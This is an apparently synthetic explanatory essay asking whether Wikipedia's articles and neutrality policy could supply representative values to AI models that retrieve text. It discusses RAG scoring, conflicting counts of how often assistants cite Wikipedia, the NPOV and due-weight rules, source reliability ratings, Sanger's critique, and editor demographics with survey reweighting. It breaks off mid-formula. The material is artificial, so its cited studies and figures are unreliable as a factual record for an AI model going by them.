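# Wikipedia as a Source of Values for AI Models That Retrieve Text

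## What it would mean for an encyclopedia to supply a model's values

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that unpaid volunteers write and edit. It has more than 300 language editions, each a separate project with its own articles and, to some degree, its own editing norms. Readers view its 65 million or more articles nearly 15 billion times a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, runs the website but leaves the writing to volunteers. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, notes that even co-founder Jimmy Wales has no special editorial privileges.

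AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini often look up text before they answer, and Wikipedia is one of their sources. Its articles can therefore affect both the facts in an answer and its norms, meaning the standards by which people judge an action right, wrong or acceptable.

A model that answers moral questions or acts on someone's behalf needs a value source, which is whatever determines the norms its answers express or its actions follow. An encyclopedia that many people have argued over in public seems less arbitrary than the preferences of one company's staff. Whether it is a better source depends largely on how representative its norms are. Norms are representative when their weight in the model's output matches their weight in some stated population, such as the adults of a country or the users of a product.

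### From a question to a grounded answer

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system also fetches relevant passages, and the model answers with them in its context. Developers call this grounding the answer. For example, if a user asks "Is it wrong to eat meat?", the system fetches passages relevant to that question before the model answers.

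In a simple version the developer first picks a corpus, the body of text to search, and cuts it into passages of a paragraph or so. A retriever, usually a small neural network called an embedder, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training has shaped the network so that passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When the user's question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector *q* and scores every passage *p* by the cosine of the angle between the two:

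sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The system adds the few highest-scoring passages to the prompt, next to the question. For the question about meat, these might be a paragraph on philosophers' arguments from animal suffering, one on religious dietary law and one on how many people in India are vegetarian. The model then writes its answer from the question, the three paragraphs and its training. Assistants that search the live web use a search engine instead of the embedder, or before it, but the later steps are much the same.

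The score measures likeness of subject and wording. It contains no information about how many people hold the view in a passage.

### Training text, retrieved text and editing rules

Wikipedia can reach a model in three ways, including retrieval. The oldest is training. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) note in *Wikimedia data for AI* that English Wikipedia made up most of the training data for BERT, a 2018 system that many people count as the first modern language model. Developers of much larger models have continued to give Wikipedia extra weight. They also use its articles to create practice tasks and test questions. After training, nobody can trace a given answer to a particular article, and later edits don't change what the model learned.

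A retrieved passage is included in the prompt, and the assistant can link to it. An edit to the source can change the assistant's answers the same day, and a developer can replace the corpus without retraining the model.

The remaining route gives the model the editors' rules as instructions instead of using the articles. Wikipedia has three core content policies: a neutral point of view, citations that readers can check, and no conclusions that go beyond the sources. Johnson and colleagues argue that a model must follow these policies to be useful to editors. Their argument concerns help with editing, and proposing the same rules for a general assistant goes further. The encyclopedia would then supply a procedure for handling disagreement, while the norms themselves would have to come from the sources the model consults.

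On October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked a federal judge in New York to accept a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, Rijo (2026) reports that the Foundation argues that training on copied text is probably fair use, but fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. On that view, a chatbot that retrieves Wikipedia text would have to follow its licence, which requires credit and the same open terms on the result. In *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, Wright (2026) presents the brief as a compromise between the positions of publishers and AI companies. As of early November, the judge had not decided whether to accept it.

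What follows is mainly about retrieval, because that is how the encyclopedia's current text, including whatever balance its editors have struck, most directly affects a model's answer.

### Reporting a norm and adopting it

"Many Hindus hold that eating beef is wrong" describes a norm that people hold, while "Eating beef is wrong" asserts the norm itself. Someone who eats beef every day can agree with the first sentence. Similarly, a model could accurately report every moral view without taking any of its own values from the encyclopedia.

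Reporting what a source says is enough for many purposes, but not when the user asks what the model itself thinks or when the model has to act. For example, an AI agent ordering lunch for thirty people can retrieve excellent passages on dietary ethics, but it still needs a rule for using them to choose an order. It might go with the majority, avoid anything that any of the thirty would object to, or ask, and the passages are compatible with all three. The rule has to come from the developer, the user or the model's training, so even flawless grounding in retrieved text supplies only part of what a source of values must.

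Wikipedia's neutrality policy pushes editors to report views rather than assert them, but articles do not always do so. Wilmot describes a dispute over the article titled "Gaza genocide". Its opening, as a CNN interviewer read it out in November 2025, defined the Gaza genocide as Israel's ongoing, intentional destruction of the Palestinian people in Gaza. The article stated this as fact, without attributing it to anyone. Wales suggested a sentence noting that governments, NGOs and legal bodies have "described or rejected" the characterization as genocide. Other editors, who had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence, objected strongly. "Genocide" both describes and condemns, so a model that retrieves the article would get a verdict from the original opening, but an account of who has reached which verdict from Wales's version.

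When it writes, the model can also lose the distinction between reporting a view and asserting it. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 11,000 search queries, once with web search and once without. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text without search and 1.5% with it. They made up 1.0% of the text in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Words of certainty also became rarer, but by less, so the answers written with search sounded more certain overall. The study did not test whether attributions such as "critics argue that" turn into plain assertions, but the loss of tentative words is a reason to check.

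### Four conditions

Suppose that in a hypothetical country 60% of adults find eating meat acceptable, 30% accept it only if the animals lived well, and 10% think it is wrong. Four conditions must hold for retrieval from Wikipedia to give a model representative norms on this question.

1. The corpus contains the norms. For meat it does, since the ethics of eating animals is a standard encyclopedic topic. It is much less clear that any article covers how frank to be with a friend whose business is failing, and assistants get questions of that sort too.
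2. The norms in the corpus are representative. The three views would need roughly 60, 30 and 10 parts of the space, or at least a clear statement of those shares. Wikipedia's editors set a view's space by its prominence in reliable published sources, which is a different quantity. The answer also depends on the population: an article that fits opinion in Canada may fit opinion in Nigeria badly, and both countries read the English edition.
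3. The retriever returns the norms in proportion. Similarity scores do nothing to secure this. A passage that puts a minority view in words close to the user's question can outrank one that puts the majority view in other words.
4. The model follows what it retrieves. It may instead fall back on its own lean, the slant it shows when it retrieves nothing, or it may take up the passages that agree with that lean and pass over the rest.

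Proportional retrieval is difficult when the retriever returns only a few passages. With three passages that each give one view, the closest match to a 60/30/10 split is two, one and none, which leaves out the view that eating meat is wrong. An exact match takes ten passages. The retriever can avoid this problem by finding a single passage that sets out all three views with their shares, such as a summary of a good opinion survey. If editors have not written one, even a fair corpus can produce a lopsided prompt.

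Errors at different steps can also cancel out. An article might give critics of meat-eating half its space because philosophers write about the subject more than people who are content to eat meat. A model biased the other way might then give those critics less weight, so that its answer happens to match the country's opinion. That match would be luck and could disappear in the next version of the model. Testing only the final answers cannot distinguish this case from one in which all four conditions hold, so each step needs its own evidence.

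### How much assistants draw on Wikipedia

None of this would matter much if assistants rarely used Wikipedia. Published counts of how often they cite it disagree wildly.

Wikipedia was the most cited domain in two academic audits. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 queries on each of 11 topics from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) typed 712 English questions on politics, health and the environment into the public versions of four assistants and collected the links. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* and Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* also give counts. Both companies sell data on how brands appear in AI answers.

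| Count | Questions | System | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 Google searches | GPT-4o-mini with search | cited for 49% of queries |
| Huang and colleagues | the same | Google AI Overviews | cited for 28% of queries |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 712 on politics, health and environment | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 3.64% of citations (English edition) |
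| Similarweb | monitored US prompts, January–February 2026 | ChatGPT | 13.15% of citations |
| Similarweb | the same | Google AI Mode | 5.21% of citations |
| Limy | prompts for 977 accounts, May 2025–August 2026 | five providers together | 0.39% of citations |
| Limy | the same | OpenAI only | 0.96% of citations |

The academic figures are closer than they look, because one is a share of queries and the other a share of links. GPT-4o-mini with search gave a median of three links per answer, so a site that appears in half the answers must account for a large share of the links. The assistants that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested gave many more links per answer. They cited Wikipedia 1,189 times in 2,848 answers, or about four times for every ten answers, which is not far from 49%. Huang and colleagues' figure is probably somewhat high for general use, though, because Google's researchers built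 Natural Questions from searches for which a Wikipedia page ranked near the top. The searches also date from around 2018.

The gap between the two companies' figures is harder to explain. Similarweb's 13.15% is 34 times Limy's 0.39%. Some of the gap comes from Limy's pooling of providers, because Google AI Mode accounts for 3.3 billion of its 7.6 billion citations and only 0.14% of those go to Wikipedia. Timing explains some more. In Limy's data, Wikipedia's share of OpenAI's citations fell from 5.32% in the first month to 0.29% in the last, and its share across all providers has stayed below 0.35% since April 2026, after Similarweb's window had closed. For January and February, which both companies cover, Limy's all-provider figures are 1.11% and 0.65%. If OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the citations in those months, as it did over the whole period, its own figure was roughly 3% to 5%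 in January and 1% to 3% in February. This rough estimate makes the gap much smaller, but Similarweb's figure is still several times higher.

The questions probably explain much of the rest. Limy's accounts are companies in fields such as insurance, travel and business software, and it classes more than half of the citations as answers to commercial prompts. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which also studied brands, found that ChatGPT cited only two pages per answer and that 64% of its citations went to the brands' own websites, which leaves few for an encyclopedia. But in Limy's data, answers to informational prompts cite Wikipedia only slightly more than answers to commercial ones do (0.42% against 0.36%), which fits this explanation less well. Perhaps even the informational prompts are ones that a company would pay to watch, such as what a travel policy covers. Neither company lists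 its prompts with its figures, so this is a guess.

Similarweb's top twenty domains for ChatGPT include media-amazon.com and squarespace-cdn.com, which mostly serve images and other files, so its count seems to include more than the pages an answer relies on. The company also gives a total of nearly 600,000 citations for ChatGPT and AI Mode together, but its percentages imply about 900,000 for ChatGPT alone. The 13% is therefore best read as a large but imprecise share of this sample.

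Samples differ this much across the field. *User First Intelligence* (2026) lists audits with samples ranging from 480 questions across eight industries to more than 366,000 citations from a public site where people compare models. A list of links is also an imperfect record of retrieval. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to evidence that the pages an assistant cites are not exactly the pages it visits.

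Links also don't show how much of an answer comes from each page. Huang and colleagues therefore split a sample of the answers into single factual statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. Wikipedia pages supported more of the answer than the average cited page did, by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini with search and 5.4 for AI Overviews. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the method favours long pages, as the researchers acknowledge, and Wikipedia articles are often long.

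Wikipedia looks like the largest single source for general-knowledge questions, with a link in about four or five answers out of ten, but it is marginal for questions about what to buy. The academic figures may already be too high if the fall that Limy recorded at OpenAI extends beyond commercial questions. None of these samples consists of moral questions. The set from Allaham and Diakopoulos comes closest, since it includes questions about public policy and political belief alongside factual ones.

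### What AI companies buy from the Foundation

Wikipedia's text is free to copy under its licence, but AI companies also pay for a reliable supply of it through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. On January 15, 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time. They joined Google, Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media. Google signed its deal in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*, and the Foundation gave no financial details of the new deals.

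The customers pay for delivery through three interfaces. One returns the latest version of a single article on request, another offers each language edition as a file that the Foundation refreshes every hour, and a third streams edits as they happen. The hourly file suits training or a company's own search index. The other two suit retrieval, and an assistant using them can pick up a change to a disputed article within moments of the edit. The Foundation promotes the service for both training and retrieval but doesn't specify which customers use it for which purpose.

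OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the January list, but a company can retrieve the articles without such a contract. That month, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia more often than it cited any other site in Similarweb's sample.

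## What the neutrality rule asks for, and whose views it weighs

Editors decide how much room an article gives each view by applying the neutral point of view policy, or NPOV. Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, posted the policy's first version in December 2001. Under the English edition's current version, articles should cover every significant view that reliable sources have published, fairly, in proportion and with as little editorial bias as possible. Editors cannot set the policy aside, even by agreement.

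An article that follows this policy will have representative norms only if the published sources happen to match the population.

### Wording and space

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Wikimedia Foundation staff, divides the neutrality rule into two parts, tone and due weight.

Tone concerns how an article words opinions and facts. In an article on smacking children, an editor may not write that smacking is wrong, because that is an opinion, but may write that a named association of paediatricians considers it wrong. To write that most people think smacking is wrong, the editor needs a published survey. The policy applies the same standard to opinions that hardly anyone disputes, so an article should not call genocide evil, though it may report that a particular person did. When no reliable source seriously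 contests a fact, the article states it in Wikipedia's own voice, meaning without naming anyone who holds it, because "scientists believe that the Earth is round" would suggest a doubt that doesn't exist.

Due weight means that an article gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, counting placement, detail and pictures as well as length. As a rough test, Wales wrote in a 2003 email that editors should find it easy to support a majority view from standard reference works and to name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view that only a tiny minority holds does not belong in Wikipedia even if it is true, except perhaps in its own article. This is why the article on the Earth does not mention people who think it is flat.

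Under the neutrality rule, editors should describe a dispute without settling it or looking for a middle position. Johnson, Liou and colleagues call the result an impartial summary, which they distinguish from impartial content. If the reliable sources on a politician are mostly harsh, a neutral article will be harsh too.

By their count of page titles, 126 of the more than 300 language editions had a comparable policy page in late 2025, but this count doesn't show how similar the policies are. Editors of different editions interpret and enforce the policy differently and have different sources to work with. For example, the Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English editors mostly rule out. Two editions could both apply due weight faithfully and still give the same viewpoints different shares of an article.

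### Biased but reliable

For Wikipedia's editors, reliability means accuracy. A source that always argues for one side can be reliable if it gets its facts right, and editors are meant to balance it against other sources instead of excluding it. Johnson, Liou and colleagues give the example of a government publication that presents only the official view. It is biased, but probably the best source on the government's position.

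Editors of the English Wikipedia have argued about some outlets so often that in 2018 they began to record the results in a list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. They debate a source in a public forum, summarise any consensus and place the source in one of five categories. The list covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so a source's absence from it does not indicate whether it is reliable.

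| Category | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it for facts | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | They have no consensus, or it depends on the use | *National Review*, Salon, *China Daily* |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos, Jewish Virtual Library |
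| Deprecated | They generally may not cite it, except on itself | *Daily Mail*, *The Epoch Times*, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it, usually after persistent abuse | OpIndia, Natural News, The Points Guy |

The ratings are not binding, and many apply only to some dates, writers or subjects. Editors accept CNET, a technology site, only for articles from before October 2020, *Forbes* only when its own staff wrote the piece, and HuffPost only on subjects other than politics. Baigutanova and colleagues, cited by Johnson, Liou and colleagues, found that only 23% of English articles cited any source on the list.

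Editors downgraded CNET's later articles partly for reasons unrelated to slant, since AI had written some of them and they contained many errors. In other cases it is harder to tell whether the objection was to accuracy or slant. In 2010 editors judged Fox News politically biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science, citing its COVID-19 coverage among other things, and by June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on both. Editors present such decisions as judgements of accuracy, but when they barred the *Daily Mail* in 2017, an editorial in *The Times* suggested that they objected more to its opinions than to its errors.

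Editors use the same test of reliability to decide which sources count when they weigh moral views. This is a problem even if every rating is fair, because good fact-checking gives a newspaper no special authority on whether smacking is wrong.

### A 30/70 population and an 80/20 article

Suppose that in some country 30% of adults think smacking a child is always wrong, and 70% think it is sometimes acceptable. Suppose also that reliable sources split 80/20 in favour of the first view, perhaps because paediatricians and child psychologists write most of them. Under due weight, the view that smacking is always wrong should get 80% of the space.

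Total variation distance measures how far apart two such splits are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV(*a*, *b*) = ½ Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

Here that gives ½ (|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5. The distance is 0 when two splits are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A distance of 0.5 means that half of the article's space would have to move from one side to the other for the article to match the country.

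The editors of this article applied the English policy correctly. It tells them to ignore how common a view is among the general public and among themselves. A more diverse group of editors who read the same sources and followed the same rule should, in principle, also arrive at 80/20.

In practice, nobody computes these shares. The policy has no formula for prominence, so editors have to judge how a standard textbook compares with forty news stories. Johnson, Liou and colleagues describe due weight as often much harder to assess than tone. An article split 70/30 might be as defensible as one split 80/20, and it would still be far from the country's 30/70 split.

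Editors can add public opinion to the article if a reliable source publishes a survey. They could then write that 70% of adults think smacking is sometimes acceptable, and a model that retrieved that sentence could report the country's view correctly. The rest of the article would still give four arguments against that view for every one in favor.

### Where values enter text that obeys the rule

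Even after editors have agreed on 80/20, they have many choices left, and each can favour one side without breaking the rule.

Editors choose what to include. An article on smacking could cover studies of its effects, the countries that ban it, religious teaching on discipline, and parents' reasons for doing it. Their choice is already limited by what their sources cover. Johnson, Liou and colleagues distinguish the bias of media organisations in deciding which stories to cover from the bias that editors add in choosing among sources. Editors can correct only the bias they add themselves. An article can also consist entirely of true statements and still favour one side. According to Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, which gives guidance to editors, most neutrality disputes begin when someone assumes that a factual claim must be neutral.

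Order and emphasis matter too. An article that opens with injuries to children reads differently from one that opens with the history of discipline, even if both contain the same sentences. The policy discourages separate sections for each side and advises editors to work the debate into the narrative, because readers tend to take the main text as true and the "Criticism" section as doubtful. This advice is especially useful for retrieval, because a paragraph from a "Criticism" section may reach the model without the text it criticises.

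Editors also have to choose labels. "Smacking", "corporal punishment" and "hitting children" can all refer to the same act, but the article needs one title. The policy favours neutral names but allows a judgemental one if it is common in reliable sources, as with the Boston Massacre. In such cases, editors adopt their sources' judgement. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger lists dozens of words that he thinks articles should use only with attribution, including "far-right", "conspiracy theorist", "misinformation" and "woke". He also complains that editors write "protest" where he would write "riot".

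What Wikipedia states in its own voice may matter most to a model, because a model relies on attribution to recognize a claim as someone's view. People close to the project disagree about the threshold. The policy requires that reliable sources not seriously contest the claim. Sanger would have an article call a claim false only if everyone agreed that it was, which he considers extremely rare. Wales told GZERO Media (2025) that taking a side would require near-unanimity within the community, and that "We say things in the voice of Wikipedia far more than we should." He had the "Gaza genocide" article in mind. According to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025), he called its central claim "highly contested".

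Under the policy, whether a claim counts as contested depends on who contests it. Some of the bodies that reject the label "genocide" are governments. A government's denial is reliable evidence of its position, but an editor could reasonably give it little weight in deciding whether genocide took place. Wales's proposed wording listed governments, NGOs and legal bodies together, which gives the governments' denials more weight than such an editor would.

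Decisions about which sources to accept also change the proportions. Suppose the 80/20 split on smacking came from 100 sources, and editors downgrade ten of the twenty that defend it because of factual errors. The remaining ninety split 80 to 10, or about 89/11, although nobody has changed their mind. In June 2024, after a discussion among 120 editors, the English edition downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, to "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The editor who summed up the discussion cited uncorrected misinformation, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. Even if the editors were right about the errors, their decision reduced the weight of a viewpoint.

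### Sanger's case for equal space

Sanger believes that the policy stopped being neutral when editors added a warning against "false balance". His January 2002 draft required articles to represent all sides fairly and not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He argues that calling the balance between two views false amounts to declaring one of them true. He would delete the phrase, give competing views about equal space, and keep even extreme minority positions in the article.

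He uses the acronym GASP, for globalist, academic, secular and progressive, to describe the views that editors now treat as significant. One of his examples is the article "Yahweh", which introduces the God of the Bible as an ancient Semitic deity of weather and war. In his view, it states secular scholars' conclusions as fact and ignores religious scholars who disagree. The example shows how far published scholarship can be from what ordinary believers think, though other articles cover God as Jews and Christians understand him. Johnson, Liou and colleagues recommend judging balance across a whole topic as well as within each article, partly because editors often split material between articles. A retriever that returns only "Yahweh" misses any balance the other articles provide.

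Sanger is partly right about the history, since editors began developing the section on undue weight in 2003, after his last draft. But an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy already told editors to "assert facts, including facts about opinions" and not to assert opinions. Editors had to decide which claims were facts, so the older rule also required them to favor some views over others, with less guidance on how to do it.

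The argument has continued alongside a dispute over Sanger's conduct. Editors of the English Wikipedia banned him indefinitely in June 2026. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that the editors cited "off-wiki canvassing", or recruiting supporters outside the site, which Sanger denies. Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's first months, defends both the ban and the rule in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). She notes that his proposal to change the rules was not itself an offence. She also argues that due weight improves articles, because editors look for more and better sources when a passage is challenged. They would have less reason to look if each side were sure of half the space.

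The main defence of due weight is that giving opposing views equal space misstates the evidence. The policy's example is the Holocaust. An article that gave one sentence to Simon Wiesenthal's account and another to David Irving's denial would suggest the matter is open, when practically every historian agrees with Wiesenthal.

### Equal space on questions of fact

Whether smacking makes children more aggressive is a factual question, and the defence of proportional coverage works well for it. If fifty good studies find that it does and two find that it doesn't, an article that gives both findings equal space will leave readers with a false idea of the research.

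Sanger's proposal is less extreme than it first appears, because he would let articles describe a view as that of a small minority. They could also report that astronomers regard the flat-Earth theory as pseudoscience, but could not call it pseudoscience in Wikipedia's own voice. A careful reader of the whole article could still learn how strong the evidence for each view is. But a model that retrieves only three paragraphs may miss the one that explains how few experts hold the view.

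His best factual example is the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He cites a 2021 CNET report that editors had either kept the theory out of articles or called it a conspiracy theory. He adds that in June 2025 an article still dismissed it as unsupported by evidence, although mainstream scientists had come to consider it highly plausible. Many virologists would dispute his account of their field, but if he is right, editors broke the due weight rule, which required them to give the theory more space as reliable sources took it more seriously. The example is then better evidence that editors can be slow or biased than that giving views proportional space is the wrong aim.

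### Equal space on questions of value

Suppose that everyone agrees on the effects of smacking but still disagrees about whether parents have a right to do it. The 80/20 split among sources then shows what people who publish tend to think, and no longer summarises evidence in the same sense. Some philosophers believe that specialists in ethics deserve deference on moral questions, as doctors do on medical ones, and on that view the split could be some evidence of which side is right. But reliable sources on smacking are mostly by doctors, psychologists, lawyers and journalists, whose expertise is in other fields. Giving both sides equal space would not misstate the evidence here, so the main defence of due weight is much weaker.

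Equal space can represent the population's views better or worse than due weight does. In the example, a 50/50 article is 0.2 from the population, while the 80/20 article is 0.5 from it. But if 95% of the population and 95% of the sources held the same view, due weight would match the population exactly and equal space would be off by 0.45. Under equal space, an article on whether slavery was wrong would give half its space to slavery's defenders.

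If every view gets equal space, each side's share also depends on how editors count the views. Suppose some people who accept smacking would allow it for any bad behaviour, and others only when a child has run into danger. Counting these as separate views makes three views instead of two, and the side that accepts smacking goes from half of the space to two thirds. A committed editor could gain space for a side just by splitting it into more views.

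Sanger mentions another option as an imperfect solution for disputes with many competing opinions. Editors could divide the space according to the views of the people the dispute affects, or of academics if the dispute is academic. For moral questions, this is much closer to representative norms than equal space or due weight. Editors would need good surveys, which don't exist for most moral questions, and would have to decide whom to ask. For example, a dispute about smacking affects children most, but surveys of adults leave them out.

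### People who publish and people who don't

Sanger complains that editors accept too narrow a range of sources. Some scholars have a more basic objection, which would apply even if editors accepted a wider range. Menking and Rosenberg (2021) offer a feminist critique of Wikipedia's theory of knowledge in *WP:NOT, WP:NPOV, and Other Stories Wikipedia Tells Us*. They describe the site as a place where people decide what the facts are, as well as a store of established facts. Markworthen and Bayer (2021) reviewed the critique for other editors in *Feminist critique of Wikipedia's epistemology, Black Americans vastly underrepresented among editors*. They recommend it as a way to understand problems with editors' assumptions about reliable sources, but expect that most editors will not read it.

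If reliability is partly a social decision, the rule favours people who already publish. A view has no weight until someone publishes it, and it gains weight as more people with access to newspapers, journals and publishers repeat it. Many people work out their moral views in families, congregations or village meetings and never write them down. Their views can enter an article once a journalist or an anthropologist describes them, but the writer chooses the terms, and the interests of the writer's profession determine how much is covered. Johnson, Liou and colleagues accept that Wikipedia can cover only what reliable sources have already documented, and that some language communities have relatively few sources in their own language.

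This restriction helps with facts, because publishers and reviewers catch some errors before editors see them. A similar benefit is harder to find when editors are judging how many people hold a norm. Gustafson's advice to look for better sources helps when those sources exist, but in the smacking example, the 70% might include millions of parents who have never published anything on the subject. A diligent editor could search for months and still find that four out of five sources disagree with those parents.

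## Who edits Wikipedia and what it leaves out

About four in five Wikipedia editors are men, and the busiest editors of the English edition mostly seem to live in rich countries. Their backgrounds are more likely to affect which articles they write and where they look for sources than how much space they give each view. Careful editors who read the same sources should in principle give each view the same space, but the due weight policy offers much less guidance on choosing articles and finding sources.

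### The editor surveys

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights* survey has gone out to editors every two years since 2020, and the latest published answers date from March and April 2024. Wiki Education, an American non-profit that brings students and academics into editing, reports in *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) that 80% of respondents identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. The figures add up to 103% because people could choose several answers. In the United States, women's share was 16–18%. The previous survey had similar results worldwide, with 80% men, 13% women and 4% gender diverse, according to Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023).

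The figures on editors' age and education are older, from a 2011 Wikimedia Foundation survey of more than 5,000 logged-in editors. According to Wikipedia's page on the results, 53% were under 30 and 28% were 40 or over. Many of those young editors are now in their thirties and forties, so if they stayed, the age profile could look quite different today. 9% had completed only primary school and 30% only secondary school, partly because 13% were under 18. In the Foundation's 2023 reader survey, 56% of readers who weren't students had at least a bachelor's degree.

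The most recent evidence on which countries editors are in comes from Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*. They took 80 English articles, half on quiet topics and half on political or cultural controversies, and looked up what they could about the most active editors of each, which gave them 800 article-editor pairs. Based on the available location data, the editor in 67.9% of the pairs was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan, which together have roughly an eighth of the world's people.

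In 14.2% of the pairs, the editor publicly identified as female. This figure measures something different from the Foundation's 14%, so their similarity is not strong confirmation. Many editors never state their gender, and the 14.2% leaves out any women among them. An editor who is active on several of the articles can also be counted more than once.

The Wikimedia Foundation emailed its next survey to editors on April 16, 2026, and aimed to close it on May 7, according to *Community Insights 2026*.

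### People who don't answer

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights 2025 Test* explains how staff recruited survey respondents up to 2024. They emailed a sample of eligible editors through the site, and anyone willing to take part had to opt in over two emails. This method misses people who edit without an account and people who ignore email from websites. In 2025 they considered recruiting editors on Wikipedia's pages instead, which would have taken one step. They dropped the idea after finding that the software failed to log about 20% of editors' responses, apparently mostly from people who used Firefox or an ad blocker. The 2026 survey still went out by email, but with only one message.

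Nobody knows how far this distorts the 2024 figures, but researchers have estimated the distortion in an earlier survey. In 2008 the Foundation and the United Nations University at Maastricht put a notice on every Wikipedia page for six days, inviting anyone to take a survey. About 179,000 people did, or 0.4% of the site's visitors in that period. Only 12.7% of the contributors among them were women, a figure the press repeated widely. But the sample seemed unrepresentative. Native Russian speakers, for example, made up 24.3% of respondents, although the Russian edition had only 2.5% of Wikipedia's readers.

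Hill and Shaw (2013), in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, realized they could correct the figure because the notice had reached readers as well as editors. A few weeks after the survey, the Pew Research Center phoned a representative sample of American adults and asked whether they looked things up on Wikipedia. Women were 49% of the readers in Pew's sample but only 39.9% of the American readers who answered the notice, so they were evidently less likely than men to respond.

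A correction for gender alone is easy to work out. Each woman's answer gets a weight of 49/39.9, or about 1.23, and each man's gets 51/60.1, or about 0.85. Before correction, 17.8% of the American editors were women. With the weights, their share becomes

(0.178 × 1.23) / (0.178 × 1.23 + 0.822 × 0.85) ≈ 0.24

Hill and Shaw's model also used age, education, marriage, children, immigration and student status. It estimated each person's probability of answering and weighted their answer by one divided by that probability. The results for women were a little lower than in the simple version, and parents were undercounted even more than women.

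| Share of editors | US, raw | US, corrected | World, raw | World, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17.8% | 22.7% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Married | 30.9% | 36.3% | 33.2% | 38.4% |
| Have children | 16.4% | 27.6% | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| Students | 46.0% | 38.5% | 47.7% | 40.3% |

The correction assumes that female editors were underrepresented among respondents to the same degree as female readers. The data can't show whether this is true. If women who edit are unusually committed, perhaps because they have put up with more to stay, they may have answered more readily than male editors, and the raw figure could even be too high. Hill and Shaw doubt this, partly because the sample included people who had stopped editing, but they don't rule it out. The worldwide figures also assume that people elsewhere respond to surveys as Americans do, which is hard to believe given the Russian numbers.

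The method needs readers and editors to answer the same survey, so it can't be applied to *Community Insights*, which goes only to editors. If *Community Insights* undercounts women by the same proportion as the 2008 survey did, women make up about 18% of editors rather than 14%. The 18% figure is a guess, because an emailed survey and a notice on a web page may discourage different people from responding, but both figures are far below half.

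### A few thousand regulars

A survey counts each editor once, but some editors make far more edits than others. According to Wikipedia's page about its community, 775,435 registered editors made at least one edit to the English edition in 2024. About half were new accounts making their first edit, which was often their last. Just over 5,000 people, fewer than 1% of the year's editors, make at least 100 edits in a given month. Together they make at least half a million edits a month.

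The gender gap in Wikipedia's text is probably wider than the gap among its editors. In a 2009 Wikimedia Foundation survey, the average man had made twice as many edits as the average woman. If that still holds, and editors are 14% women and 80% men, women make 14 / (14 + 2 × 80), or about 8%, of the two groups' edits. StoryData's *Wiki... Women?* gives one reason for the difference. Among newcomers to the Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque editions from 2018 to 2022, women tended to stop editing sooner than men, especially in the first few weeks. But the women who stayed and became very active tended to write longer texts, so edit counts may understate their contribution.

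The group that shapes an article can be even smaller when the subject is disputed. Baker and Al Sawadi found that small groups of editors dominated the discussion more often on controversial articles than on quiet ones. A survey of all editors is therefore weak evidence about the few who settle the wording of one such article.

### Reweighting people and reweighting text

Pollsters routinely correct a lopsided sample by giving some answers more weight than others. Suppose 940 editors, 140 women and 800 men, answer whether smacking a child is always wrong. This matches the 14-to-80 ratio of women to men in the 2024 survey, leaving out everyone else for simplicity. To give women and men equal weight, a pollster counts each woman's answer as 470/140, or 3.36 answers, and each man's as 470/800, or 0.59.

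The result is less precise, because so much now depends on 140 people. Pollsters measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. If *sᵢ* is a group's share of the sample, *tᵢ* is the share it should have, and answers vary about as much in one group as in the other, then

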